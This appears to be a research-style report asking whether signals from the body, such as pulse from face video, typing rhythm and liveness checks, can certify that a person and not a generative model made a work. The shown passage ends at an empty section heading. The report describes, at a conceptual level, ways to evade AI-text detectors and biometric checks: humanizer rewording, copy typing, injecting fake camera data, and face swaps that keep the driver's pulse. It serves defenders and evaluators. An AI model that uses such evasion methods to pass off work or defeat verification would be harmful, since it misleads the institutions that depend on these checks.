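# Can signals from a living body prove that a person, and not a generative model, made a work?

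## What a certificate of human authorship would have to show

A certificate of human authorship is a statement, usually a digital signature, that a particular work was made by a person and not by a generative model (an AI system that produces text, images, sound or video). Some researchers and companies propose to base such certificates on signals from the maker's body or behaviour during the work, such as pulse, voice vibrations, small hand movements or typing rhythm. An early proposal for text came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in the United States. Its system would sign typed text as "likely" human-generated, and websites could check the signature before ranking or admitting the text. In March 2023 the system was at the second of nine technology readiness levels, which means that the concept had been formulated but there was no working product.

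### From the finished text to the record of its making

Examining the finished work is the more familiar approach, and for ordinary text it now succeeds most of the time. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models, given one document at a time and no tools, could tell who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts that a model had written in full. Gemini flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people as AI-written, and Pangram flagged none. The research group Epoch AI got similar results with detector versions from June 2026. Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, flagged none of 495 human passages from before 2022, and missed at most two of 297 passages that a model had written from a short prompt.

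Detection gets harder when someone tries to evade it. Epoch AI also showed models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results overall, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 642 published abstracts or draft new ones from the articles, then ran the output through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewords text so that it scores as human. Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96%. The team did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so the rewording may have introduced errors that this figure does not reflect.

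Detection also depends on which model wrote the text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which can continue a text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. When one base model continued an opening sentence written by a person, GPTZero and Pangram gave its continuations average human probabilities of 97% and 99%. The averages for the instruction-tuned version of the same model were 30% and 17%. Xu and colleagues infer that the detectors respond more to traces of the tuning than to machine origin. According to the University of Florida (2026), the computer scientist Traynor and his co-authors judged commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". That judgment is hard to reconcile with the results on unaltered model text, but it fits the results on disguised text.

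Detectors give inconsistent results on texts that a person and a model both shaped. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts that a model had only reworded, while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. In a small trial on ten passages by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026), Pangram flagged none that a model had proofread or copy-edited. The prompts may explain the difference, since Karr and colleagues asked for more human-like prose and did not restrict the model to corrections. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested openly available detectors at a setting that flags 1% of human text. The best two caught 91% and 94% of text straight from a model, but only 31% and 15% of human text that a model had reworded.

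Whether 31% is too low or too high depends on what the reader wanted to know. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a text's "genesis", meaning who produced each piece of it and with what prompt, from the norm for which uses of AI are acceptable. The genesis is a matter of fact, but the final text ordinarily doesn't show it, so the team had to build an editor that logged every change and prompt while 99 people wrote with and without a model.

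Institutions have begun to ask for such records. NeurIPS required that submissions to its 2026 position paper track, which takes argumentative papers, be written substantially by people. The chairs rejected 178 submissions, 18% of the total, based on detector scores and, in some cases, further evidence. For another 123, they requested a version history showing the paper before AI edits, after the most substantial AI edits and as submitted. They expect such an "audit trail" to become a default. Gortmaker (2026) makes a similar proposal for teaching in *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, arguing that detection scores are a black box. However, a version history contains no signal from a body, and an AI agent can also draft and revise in an online editor. These limits have led to interest in process attestation, a tamper-evident record of how a document grew,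 which can include the writer's typing behaviour.

### What a signal could establish

The narrowest thing a signal can show is liveness, which means that the signal comes from a living person at the sensor now. A bank's app tests for liveness when it checks whether the camera is pointed at a customer's face or at a photograph. Presence means that a living person was at the device while the work was being entered, so a liveness test at nine o'clock does not show that anyone was present at ten.

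Identity is the additional fact that the person is a particular individual, which systems usually establish by comparing the signal with an earlier sample. Binding is a verifiable link between a recorded signal and one particular work. Without it, anyone could attach a genuine recording to a different work.

Origination means that a person thought up the content rather than copied it. Condrey (2026) argues in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that several proposals for typed text confuse origination with presence, the fact that a person did the typing. Someone copying a text also types it, so evidence of typing does not by itself show that the typist composed the text.

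A work's words and ideas can also come from different sources. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two, counting a document's claims, events and organisation as its ideas. Its example is an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2026. Pangram rated the piece as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. The editor of the opinion pages defended it as his genuine opinion. The dispute was about how much of the argument and wording had to be Druckenmiller's. A recording of his pulse during the drafting would not have helped either side, because nobody doubted that he was alive or that he held the view.

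Certificates also differ in whether they identify the author. "Some human made this" is a weaker claim than "this named person made this". Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, calls the first a species-level claim and designs a system for that claim alone. The system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An author who wants a name on the certificate adds an ordinary digital signature. LLNL made the same division. Its basic product was an anonymous signature, with an optional link to a fingerprint scanner or typing biometrics.

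A certificate showing that some human made the work is enough for a website that wants to keep out automated posts. It is not enough for a university, because a student could hire a human ghostwriter. A certificate showing that a particular person made the work requires that person to give up anonymity and usually to provide a biometric sample.

### The argument in five premises

The case for certificates from body signals rests on five premises:

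1. A living body gives a signal that a test can tell from imitations.
2. The recording is what an honest sensor picked up.
3. The signal belongs to the making of this particular work.
4. Whoever made the recorded movements originated the content.
5. The errors and the intrusion into privacy are tolerable for the purpose.

If any of premises 1 to 4 fails, the conclusion is unsupported. Even small doubts about each premise add up. If each held in 95% of the cases where the earlier ones held, all four would hold in only about 81% (0.95⁴). Premise 5 concerns whether to use certificates at all. A system might identify human work fairly well but still reject too many honest people, or collect too much information about them, to be worth adopting.

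Premises 1 and 2 fail in different ways. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the sensor an imitation, such as a photograph, a mask or a replayed video, and succeeds only if the test cannot tell it from a living person. In an injection attack, somebody bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the software, so even a perfect pulse sensor gives no protection. Authorship certificates are particularly exposed to injection attacks, because the author usually owns the computer that gathers the evidence and may have a motive to fabricate it. Condrey calls this "trust inversion".

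| Premise | A way for it to fail | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distinctive living signal | A forged pulse or forged typing rhythm passes | What anti-spoofing tests establish; Reading a pulse from face video; Heart, voice and movement sensors; Better forgeries, better detectors and the worth of a certificate |
| 2. Honest sensor | Software supplies data that no sensor measured | What anti-spoofing tests establish; Heart, voice and movement sensors; Tying a recording to a particular work |
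| 3. Signal belongs to the work | A real recording accompanies the wrong text | Tying a recording to a particular work |
| 4. Mover is originator | A person types out somebody else's words | Typing rhythm and who typed the text; Evidence that a person composed the words |
| 5. Tolerable errors and intrusion | The system refuses people with unusual bodies, or exposes their health | Privacy and the people wrongly refused; Better forgeries, better detectors and the worth of a certificate |

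### Five test cases

Five cases put the premises under strain:

- Case 1: a student types out a chatbot's essay by hand.
- Case 2: a secretary types a novelist's dictation.
- Case 3: a paralysed writer composes by speech or eye control.
- Case 4: a person with a verified pulse watches an AI agent write.
- Case 5: a writer reworks a model's outline in their own words.

A living person is at the device in all five cases, so even a perfect test of liveness or presence could not distinguish between them, which a certificate of authorship has to do.

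The first three premises are true of the student in Case 1. The body is alive, the keyboard records what the fingers did, and the recording belongs to the essay. Only premise 4 is false. This practice, known as copy typing, needs no technical skill. Condrey estimates that copying a 500-word essay takes about ten minutes at 50 words per minute.

Premise 4 also fails in case 2, but the originator is human, since the secretary typed a novel that the novelist composed. A certificate that some human made the book would be true, although the typing would not be evidence for it, and a certificate in the secretary's name would be false. A system could instead record the novelist's voice during the dictation. It would then have to bind the recording to the typed pages, which brings in premise 3, and it could not distinguish a novelist composing aloud from one reading out a model's draft.

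The paralysed writer in Case 3 originated every word but may be refused a certificate. Speech recognition software inserts whole phrases at a time, and an eye-controlled keyboard produces slow selections instead of key presses. Condrey's zero-knowledge system accepts a session only if features such as the entropy of the intervals between key presses fall within ranges drawn from a human population, and a writer who presses no keys produces no such intervals. The case is a problem for premise 1, because a living author may not produce the expected signal, and for premise 5, because the error harms somebody who has few other ways to write.

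In Case 4 the pulse is real and the sensor records it accurately. But the heart would have beaten the same way if the agent had written a different text or none, so the recording shows nothing about how the work was made, and premise 3 fails. Adding a timestamp and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file would show only that the pulse and the file existed at the same time. A useful binding has to depend on something the person did to the text.

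Case 5 makes premise 4 a question of degree. Dycke and colleagues describe a common rule that counts a document as AI-generated once the share of words from a model passes some threshold. In case 5 that share is zero because the writer chose every word, but the plot or argument came from the model. The writer's movements are of little help either, because, as Condrey points out, a person who types a model's argument while composing some sentences afresh will genuinely pause to think.

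In this case, the text can carry more evidence than the typing. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science students and academics write 50 stories from outlines of model-written stories. Pangram, which looks at wording, flagged 8% of the human-written stories. IdeaLens, a detector the team trained on outlines instead of full texts, flagged 68%. Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose models on stories from the same collection. Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 30% of them, the lowest share, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 98%, the highest. But the writers followed the outlines closely, and someone who changed the plot while writing would presumably leave fewer signs of its source.

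### Measuring the errors

A certification test has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of cases without the certified property that pass the test. The false rejection rate is the share of cases with the property that fail it. If the certificate is meant to show that a person originated the work, certifying the student in Case 1 is a false acceptance and refusing the paralysed writer is a false rejection. Nobody can score Case 5 until the issuer decides how much of the content must come from the person. Because AI-text detectors look for AI, a "false positive" in studies of them is a human text labelled as AI, which corresponds to a false rejection here.

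Suppose a test gives each of seven essays a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Five are genuine and score 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Two are fakes and score 0.4 and 0.9. If the examiner rejects everything above 0.35, both fakes and one genuine essay fail, so the false acceptance rate is 0% and the false rejection rate is 20%. If the limit is 0.7 instead, all the genuine essays and one fake pass, so the false acceptance rate rises to 50% and the false rejection rate falls to 0%.

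AUC ("area under the curve") summarises the scores regardless of where the examiner sets the limit. It is the chance that the test ranks a random fake above a random genuine case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The seven essays make ten pairs of one fake and one genuine essay. The fake has the higher score in nine of them, so the AUC is 0.9.

The choice of threshold is therefore a matter of policy as much as engineering. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a BFI research brief on work by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, treats it this way. They tested text detectors at the thresholds that best separated human from AI text, and again at thresholds based on how much of each kind of error an institution would accept. Accuracy still varied widely between detectors. Pangram's error rates were close to zero, while open-source detectors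 misclassified up to 78% of human text.

Showing that an error rate is low also requires a large sample. There were no false positives among Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but at the usual 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because several passages came from each author. At a university that checks 50,000 honest essays a year, a rate of 0.6% would mean wrongly refusing 300 of them.

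An AUC also measures a test's performance only against the fakes that the researchers included. Condrey trained five classifiers on typing data, and all five reached an AUC of 1.000 against software that pressed keys at nearly even intervals. The same classifiers accepted as human at least 99.8% of sessions in which software imitated human timing.

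## What anti-spoofing tests establish

Research on biometric anti-spoofing supplies much of the evidence on premises 1 and 2, which concern whether a test can tell a living body from an imitation and whether the data came from a trustworthy sensor. Banks and government agencies often need to check online that a new customer is really in front of the camera, and the field grew out of fraudsters' attempts to fool these checks. Most of the work concerns faces.

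### The path from skin to verdict

In a typical check, a camera turns light from the face into an image, and an app sends the image to a server. Software on the server tests the image for signs of an imitation, usually compares the face with the photo on an identity document, and returns a verdict.

A presentation attack takes place in front of the camera, while an injection attack takes place between the camera and the software that analyses the image. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft from the International Organization for Standardization, describes two routes for an injection attack. The attacker can make the system accept other software or hardware as a camera, or can leave the real camera running and replace its data before it reaches the software. Both routes require partial control of the device, so most injection attacks happen on unsupervised devices.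 Computers are easier targets than phones, where the attacker may need to remove built-in protections and know how to reverse-engineer apps.

The injected data can be an old recording, an altered recording such as a deepfake, or wholly synthetic data. According to ISO, an impostor's sample must look natural, pass the system's quality checks and match the person being impersonated. A dishonest author has an easier task, because an anonymous certificate that "some human made this" requires no match, and a certificate in the author's own name requires a match only to the author's own face. The author could inject a recording of an earlier, genuine session. Software that looks for signs of forgery would find none in the face, because the face is real.

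### Cues that separate a face from a copy

A printed or on-screen copy of a face usually loses fine skin texture and shifts colours, and filming a screen can add moiré, a wavy interference pattern. Yu, Zhao and Lei (2022), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, report that image-quality measures detect screen replays, poor prints and crude masks, but miss high-quality prints and lifelike masks. Texture measures also need a sharp picture, and they reject many genuine users when the picture is poor.

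Depth is a more direct cue, since a photograph is flat and a face is not. A depth camera measures the shape of the face, while software with only an ordinary camera has to estimate it from a single picture, which many different shapes could have produced. A mask has depth, so it passes either check. Material is another cue, because skin reflects light differently from paper, glass or resin, particularly in near-infrared light. In their review, Yu and colleagues rate the common sensors by how well they support detection of each kind of artefact, but these ratings are judgments, not measured error rates.

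| Sensor | Printed photo | Screen replay | 3D mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour camera | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Depth camera | Good | Good | Poor |
| Near-infrared camera | Good | Good | Medium |
| Colour and depth | Good | Good | Medium |
| Colour and near-infrared | Good | Good | Good |
| All three | Good | Good | Good |

An ordinary laptop webcam belongs in the first row. Some detectors also look for a pulse in the video, because a mask does not have one.

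Early commercial systems checked for a blink or a nod, on the assumption that a photograph stays still. Attackers responded with videos, and with photographs that had holes cut for their own eyes. Systems that analyse smaller involuntary movements have trouble detecting replayed videos and printed photographs that someone bends or shakes.

A prompt makes replay harder, because an earlier recording is unlikely to contain the right response. If the only possible prompts are to turn left then right or right then left, a prepared video will fit half the time. ISO suggests having more than a hundred possible sequences, so that attackers cannot prepare for all of them. *Deep Learning Meets Liveness Detection* (Sabaghi, Oghbaie and colleagues, 2021) describes a version called Face Flashing, which needs no action from the user. The phone's screen flashes random patterns of light and the camera checks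 that the face reflects them at the right instant, which an attacker's own screen can hardly match. But a deepfake generated live can respond to a request to turn the head. The ISO draft, from April 2025, relies on live forgeries having more visible defects than ones prepared in advance, an advantage that will shrink if live forgery improves.

Most current detectors are neural networks that learn their own cues from labelled examples of real and fake faces. Sabaghi and colleagues conclude that these networks perform acceptably on data like their training data but are unreliable on unseen data. For example, a network trained to separate real faces from faces replayed on a tablet may learn to detect the tablet's frame. It would then score well on any test set in which the frame is visible, but fail when an attacker crops it out.

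### How a laboratory tests a product

The international standard for testing these products, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers presentation attacks only. Its two basic measures are error rates for deciding whether a live person is at the sensor. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which corresponds to false acceptance, is the share of attacks that the system takes for genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which corresponds to false rejection, is the share of genuine users that the system takes for attackers. Averages over several kinds of artefact can mislead. If a laboratory tries ten kinds equally often and the system stops nine every time but never stops the tenth, its average APCER is 10%, yet an attacker who knows about the tenth will always succeed.

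Laboratories choose the artefacts and often group them into classes by how much effort they take to make. In recent American government tests, class A takes the least effort and class C the most. A laboratory can include only attacks that it already knows how to carry out.

Whoever relies on the result decides how low the error rates must be. For remote identity checks, the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology require that the system accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks. This figure covers the whole system, including the comparison with the victim's face, so some of the protection may come from that comparison. An anonymous certificate of authorship would not have a face comparison.

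A limit of 7% is also loose if somebody can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a mask that failed once will probably fail again, and a bank can lock an account after a few failures. But an author who records at home and submits only the sessions that pass faces no limit on attempts, unless the certificate issuer sees all of them.

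### Results on unfamiliar attacks and conditions

Researchers have published many collections of real and fake faces, but they are of limited use for judging products. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* that developers can train on the public collections, and that a product does better on data it was trained on. Independent evaluations therefore use new or secret data.

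*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on images that NIST had kept secret. Several developers' algorithms were good at detecting printed photographs, screen replays and flexible silicone masks. Other kinds of attack produced high error rates in every algorithm. However, descriptions of all the attack types were public, so developers could have prepared for them. The evaluation did not include prompts, depth cameras or infrared, and products that use these may do better.

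The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since run two tests of commercial systems. Some systems were "active", requiring the user to do something for the camera, and others were "passive", analysing a picture or video taken beforehand. The first test involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. According to *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, a trade-press article in Biometric Update, four of the 21 systems stopped every attack. Against screens and printouts, the simplest artefacts, the median system made errors on 2% of attacks and the worst on 88%. The median active system accepted only 85% of genuine users, and the error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 but 20% for older people.

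The second test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) of 2025, set targets for both kinds of error. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems met the minimum requirement for stopping attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Eight of the passive systems met the requirement for accepting genuine users, so most of them were convenient but let too many attacks through.

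DHS kept the suppliers anonymous, so most of what is known about individual products comes from the suppliers themselves. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a company press release, says that Identy.io's active system was the only one of the 18 to accept no attacks. This appears to be the anonymous system that refused about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports another supplier's claim that its active system stopped all attacks in classes A and B and its passive system stopped all those in class C, the hardest. If both companies are right, Aware's active system accepted at least one class C attack, and its passive system accepted at least one from an easier class. A system that stops elaborate attacks may therefore still miss simpler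 ones.

Unfamiliar conditions can also lead systems to refuse genuine users. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on new selfies from 634 volunteers, with no attacks among them. The suppliers had set their systems to refuse 1% of genuine users, and the benchmark allowed up to 3% on whichever of three phones gave the worst result. Seven systems met the benchmark in office lighting with staff guiding the volunteers. Four met it when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in low light. One system refused nobody in office light, but in low light it refused 66% of the volunteers on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung. A writer working at night by the light of a screen would also be in low light.

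### Standards for injection attacks

These figures don't bear much on premise 2, because the data in all of these tests came from a real camera. Standards for injection attacks are much newer. The European Committee for Standardization published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099) in 2024. As of July 2026, it was the only formal specification in operation for showing resistance to injection, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. ISO/IEC 25456, which builds on it, was still in development at that time. A separate European specification for identity checks, ETSI TS 119 461, already requires injection testing and documented evidence of it.

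At the lowest level of testing in the ISO draft of April 2025, a supplier can assess its own product. At the "substantial" level, a laboratory spends 25 working days and tries at least ten kinds of forged sample and two methods of injection, including some that the product's documentation does not list. The "high" level requires at least 30 days, 15 kinds of sample and three methods. Requiring unlisted attacks improves on testing only with attacks that the developer expects.

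The laboratory then scores each successful attack by the effort it took. Suppose an expert needs three weeks to develop an attack, using ordinary equipment and public information, and a layperson with the expert's tools can then repeat it in an afternoon. Development scores 6 points for time and 5 for expertise, and the repetition scores 3 for time and none for expertise. If the other criteria add nothing, the total is 14, which makes the attack "basic" (10 to 19 points). A product has to withstand attacks only up to the level at which it seeks approval. At the substantial level, an attack worth 40 points or more doesn't count, so a product can pass even if the laboratory defeats it. This is reasonable, since no product can withstand unlimited effort, but a pass shows only that the laboratory found no successful attack that took less than a set amount of effort.

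The draft also leaves out the evaluation of cryptographic hardware. Yet according to the draft, defences against injection usually depend on cryptography, because an app cannot verify that its data came from the trusted camera. A product could therefore pass the test without anyone having examined its cryptographic hardware, the part that would best support premise 2.

NIST makes a similar distinction in its guidelines. It requires providers of remote identity checks to use technical controls, such as detecting fake cameras and tampered phones, that make it more likely that the data came from a genuine sensor. It recommends, but does not require, that providers authenticate the camera or have the device prove cryptographically what it is. NIST also warns that liveness checks make injection harder but don't cover every case.

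### What a pass supports

A pass from a well-tested system is good evidence that a living person was at the sensor at that moment, provided any attacker used a method resembling those in the test. The strength of this evidence also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 sessions are fake. With the error rates of Paravision's system in RIVR, about 896 genuine sessions and two fake ones would pass, so a pass would be right 99.8% of the time. If the attackers instead found an injection method that the system never detects, all 100 fakes would pass, and a pass would be right 90% of the time, which is no better than assuming every session is genuine. An issuer cannot tell from RIVR's results which of these situations it is in.

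A check gives evidence that a person was present only at the moment it was made, and this limitation matters more for writing than for banking. One of the better active systems in RIVR took 23 seconds per check, while an essay takes hours. Repeating the check would cover more of the writing time, but it would also wrongly refuse more genuine writers. If each check had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing a genuine user and the errors were independent, a check every ten minutes for three hours would interrupt about 17% of honest writers at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁸). In practice, errors would probably cluster among people with dark rooms or unsuitable phones, so fewer writers would be affected, but some of them would fail repeatedly.

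Nor does a liveness test help against copy typing, since the student in Case 1 has no need to fake a face.

### Layered checks and trusted cameras

Defenders of biometric checks reply that no single test has to be perfect. An attacker who injects a video must evade fake-camera detection, respond correctly to a random prompt and leave no visible traces of forgery, all in one session. ISO recommends combining defences for this reason. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several algorithms improved performance in NIST's evaluation, which is some evidence of the benefit.

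How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if the same forgeries fooled both. Two networks trained on similar collections of fakes are likely to share weaknesses. A detector of fake cameras and a detector of forged faces should share fewer, because they test for different things. Adding checks also increases false rejections. If each of two checks wrongly rejects 3% of users and a user must pass both, up to 6% will be rejected.

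The stronger version of the reply relies on trusted capture hardware, such as a camera that signs each image with a secret key stored inside it, so that the server can reject anything unsigned. This would block the easier kinds of injection and force an attacker to extract the key or tamper with the camera. It would help most against bulk fraud. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics note that presentation attacks are generally manual and small in scale, while an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat it at volume. They consider signing in the camera's own software technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, and Biometric Update reports that many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

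Signing images would not stop presentation attacks, because a trusted camera will sign a picture of a mask or a high-quality screen. Attackers tend to move to whichever point is weaker. A speaker quoted in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* said that good screen detection pushes attackers towards injection, and secure cameras would presumably push some of them back. Still, the defenders are right that signing makes attacks harder. A website trying to keep out thousands of automated accounts would gain a lot if each account needed a physical mask and a person to hold it up. A university would gain much less, because a student who wants one certificate needs only one successful session and can show the camera their own living face.

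## Reading a pulse from face video

Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) estimates a person's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, which an ordinary webcam can pick up. Medical researchers developed it to measure heart rate without touching the patient. Others then proposed it as a test for masks and later for deepfakes, reasoning that an artificial face has no blood flowing through it. If that reasoning were sound, rPPG would strongly support premise 1, that a test can tell a living body from imitations.

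### From skin colour to heart rate

Each heartbeat briefly pushes more blood into the small vessels of the face. Haemoglobin, the pigment in red blood cells, absorbs light, so the skin then reflects slightly less of it. *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2025) puts the change at typically less than 1% of a pixel's intensity, too little for a viewer to notice.

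To measure the pulse, software finds the face in every frame, compensates for head movement, and averages the colour of the skin. Random fluctuations in a single pixel are larger than the change caused by the pulse, but averaging thousands of pixels cancels most of these fluctuations. This gives one red, one green and one blue value per frame, or three series of 300 values for a ten-second video at 30 frames per second.

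The green series often shows a pulse on its own, but a small head movement or a flickering lamp can change it more than a heartbeat does. Most methods therefore combine the three colours. Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, set out the steps of a common method called CHROM. The software divides each colour by its average over the video, so that R, G and B all vary around 1, and then calculates:

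- X = 3R − 2G
- Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B
- pulse trace = X − αY, where α is the standard deviation of X divided by the standard deviation of Y

Suppose a lamp brightens by 1%. R, G and B all rise from 1 to 1.01, and so do X and Y. With α equal to 1, the trace stays at zero. If instead the skin absorbs slightly more green light and G falls from 1 to 0.999, X rises to 1.002, Y falls to 0.999, and the trace rises to 0.003, three times the size of the change in G. In practice the cancellation is imperfect, because a real pulse affects all three colours and α is close to 1 only when changes in brightness outweigh all other changes.

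The software then removes frequencies outside the range of human heart rates, usually about 0.7 to 4 cycles per second (Hz), or 42 to 240 beats per minute. It splits the remaining trace into its component frequencies and takes the strongest as the heart rate. If the strongest frequency is 1.2 Hz, the heart rate is 72 beats per minute (1.2 × 60).

Taking the strongest frequency in the trace as the heart rate can mislead. Any trace has a strongest frequency, and after filtering it will almost always lie in the range of human heart rates, so the software can report a believable heart rate even from a video of a wall. A liveness test therefore also has to check how far that frequency stands out from the noise, or whether the signals from different parts of the face match.

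Pulse estimates from face video are accurate under good conditions. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) tested three methods on four people who kept still, and the average error was at most 0.16 beats per minute. On recordings with more movement, it was between 2 and 3.5. Using more video for each estimate also helps. When Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) cut the amount from ten seconds to five in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, the spread of the errors tripled from 1.4 to 4.2 beats per minute. Pulse is probably harder to read from a writer at a laptop than from a volunteer in a studio, because writers look down at the keyboard and the screen casts changing light on their faces.

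### The premise that a synthetic face has no pulse

*A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) dates the first pulse tests against fake faces to 2016. One detected printed photographs and even high-quality masks, but generally missed replayed video, because a good recording of a living face includes its colour changes and a screen reproduces them. The developers therefore added a texture test to detect screens. In their 2022 review, Yu and colleagues repeated the warning that a replay may still contain a weak pulse.

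Deepfakes seemed to be a better target because the software that makes them was not designed to reproduce blood flow. Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019), in *FakeCatcher*, compared the pulse to the special mark on a genuine banknote. They argued that physics and biology leave such a mark in every real video and that generative models do not reproduce it. They extracted pulse signals from three regions of the face and checked whether the signals were consistent with each other and over time. Their detector classified 91% to 96% of videos correctly in four collections.

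In *DeepRhythm* (2020), Qi, Guo and colleagues made a weaker claim. They accepted that a fake might still have a heart rhythm, but conjectured that its pattern would differ from that of a real one. Their detector correctly classified 98% of the videos in FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated faces, but only 64% of those in a collection it had not been trained on. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues adapted a heart-rate estimator into a detector called DeepFakesON-Phys. In *PulseGuard* (2026), Harraq and Aldwairi cite an AUC of 0.999 for this detector on Celeb-DF-v2, another standard collection.

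These figures show that the detectors could tell real videos from fake ones in those collections, but not that they did so by measuring a pulse, and early results gave reason to doubt it. When Qi and colleagues reduced their system to a standard map of pulse signals, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Magnifying the changes in the video raised it to 84%. The largest later gain, from 85% to about 97%, came from adding a network that scored each frame independently and so could not measure a rhythm.

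FakeCatcher's results contained a similar clue. Seibold and colleagues point out that its developers separated real from fake videos better using frequencies between 4.68 and 15 Hz than using heart-rate frequencies. A heart beating at 4.68 Hz would beat 281 times per minute.

In *On using rPPG signals for DeepFake detection*, D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues (2023) took eight uncompressed videos with pulse readings from a sensor and swapped the faces between them. The swaps had a much weaker pulse than the originals, but some of it remained. A detector told real videos from fake ones better with the heart-rate frequencies removed than with only those frequencies. With heavy compression, the heart-rate frequencies were generally more useful than the others, even though the pulse was about equally faint in real and fake videos. The team used only one face-swapping tool, and noted that the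 other frequencies might contain different bodily signals, such as breathing. Even so, a "pulse detector's" accuracy was evidently a poor guide to how much pulse the video contained.

### Pulses inherited from the driver video

A face swap starts from real footage, called the driver video. The software keeps the head movements and expressions of the person in that footage but replaces that person's face with somebody else's. Seibold and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, asked whether the original person's pulse remains in the swapped video.

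The researchers filmed twelve people in a studio as they talked, read and chatted with the supervisor, and recorded some of them with an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a pulse sensor on the skin. They then trained a separate network for each pair of people and produced 858 face swaps. Another 32 came from DeepFaceLive, an open-source tool that swaps faces in real time.

Heart rates read from the genuine videos differed from the sensor readings by an average of 1.80 beats per minute. The average difference from the driver's sensor readings was 1.85 for the researchers' own face swaps and 3.24 for the live tool. A check of heart rate alone could hardly have distinguished the swaps from the genuine videos.

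The team also compared how the heart rate changed over time in each fake and in its driver video. The median correlation was 0.55 for their own swaps and 0.89 for the live tool. The live tool could have both the larger error and the higher correlation because correlation measures whether two rates rise and fall together. A seated person's heart rate changes little, so small errors can lower the correlation even when the average is right. A statement from the institute, Fraunhofer HHI's *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025), says that the patterns "matched exactly", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

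The pulse in these videos comes from the driver video. Nobody trained the networks to produce a heartbeat, but they redraw the face from each frame of the driver video, and some of the driver's faint colour changes pass into the result. The copied pulse is weaker than the original. The ratio of pulse to noise was −1.97 decibels in genuine videos and −3.35 in the fakes, about a quarter lower. In the FaceForensics++ fakes, which are older and noisier, the correlation with the driver's pulse ranged from −0.23 to 0.91, so some fakes lose the pulse altogether.

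*Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir, 2026) repeated the comparison with 81 people from two public collections that include sensor readings. The average error was 3.13 beats per minute for genuine videos and 5.70 for 594 face swaps. It was 12.51 for another 594 videos made by motion transfer, which animates a recording of a person with movements from a different video, so most of the person's original pulse was gone. How much of the pulse survives therefore depends on the method of forgery, and face swapping preserves a lot of it.

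Somebody using a live face-swapping tool is a living person in front of the camera, and the pulse in the video is their own. A certificate stating only that some human was present is therefore correct, although the face is false, but one that names the person whose face appears is wrong. If the driver video is an old recording, even the anonymous certificate is wrong, because the pulse belongs to somebody who may not be there.

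### What pulse-based detectors learn

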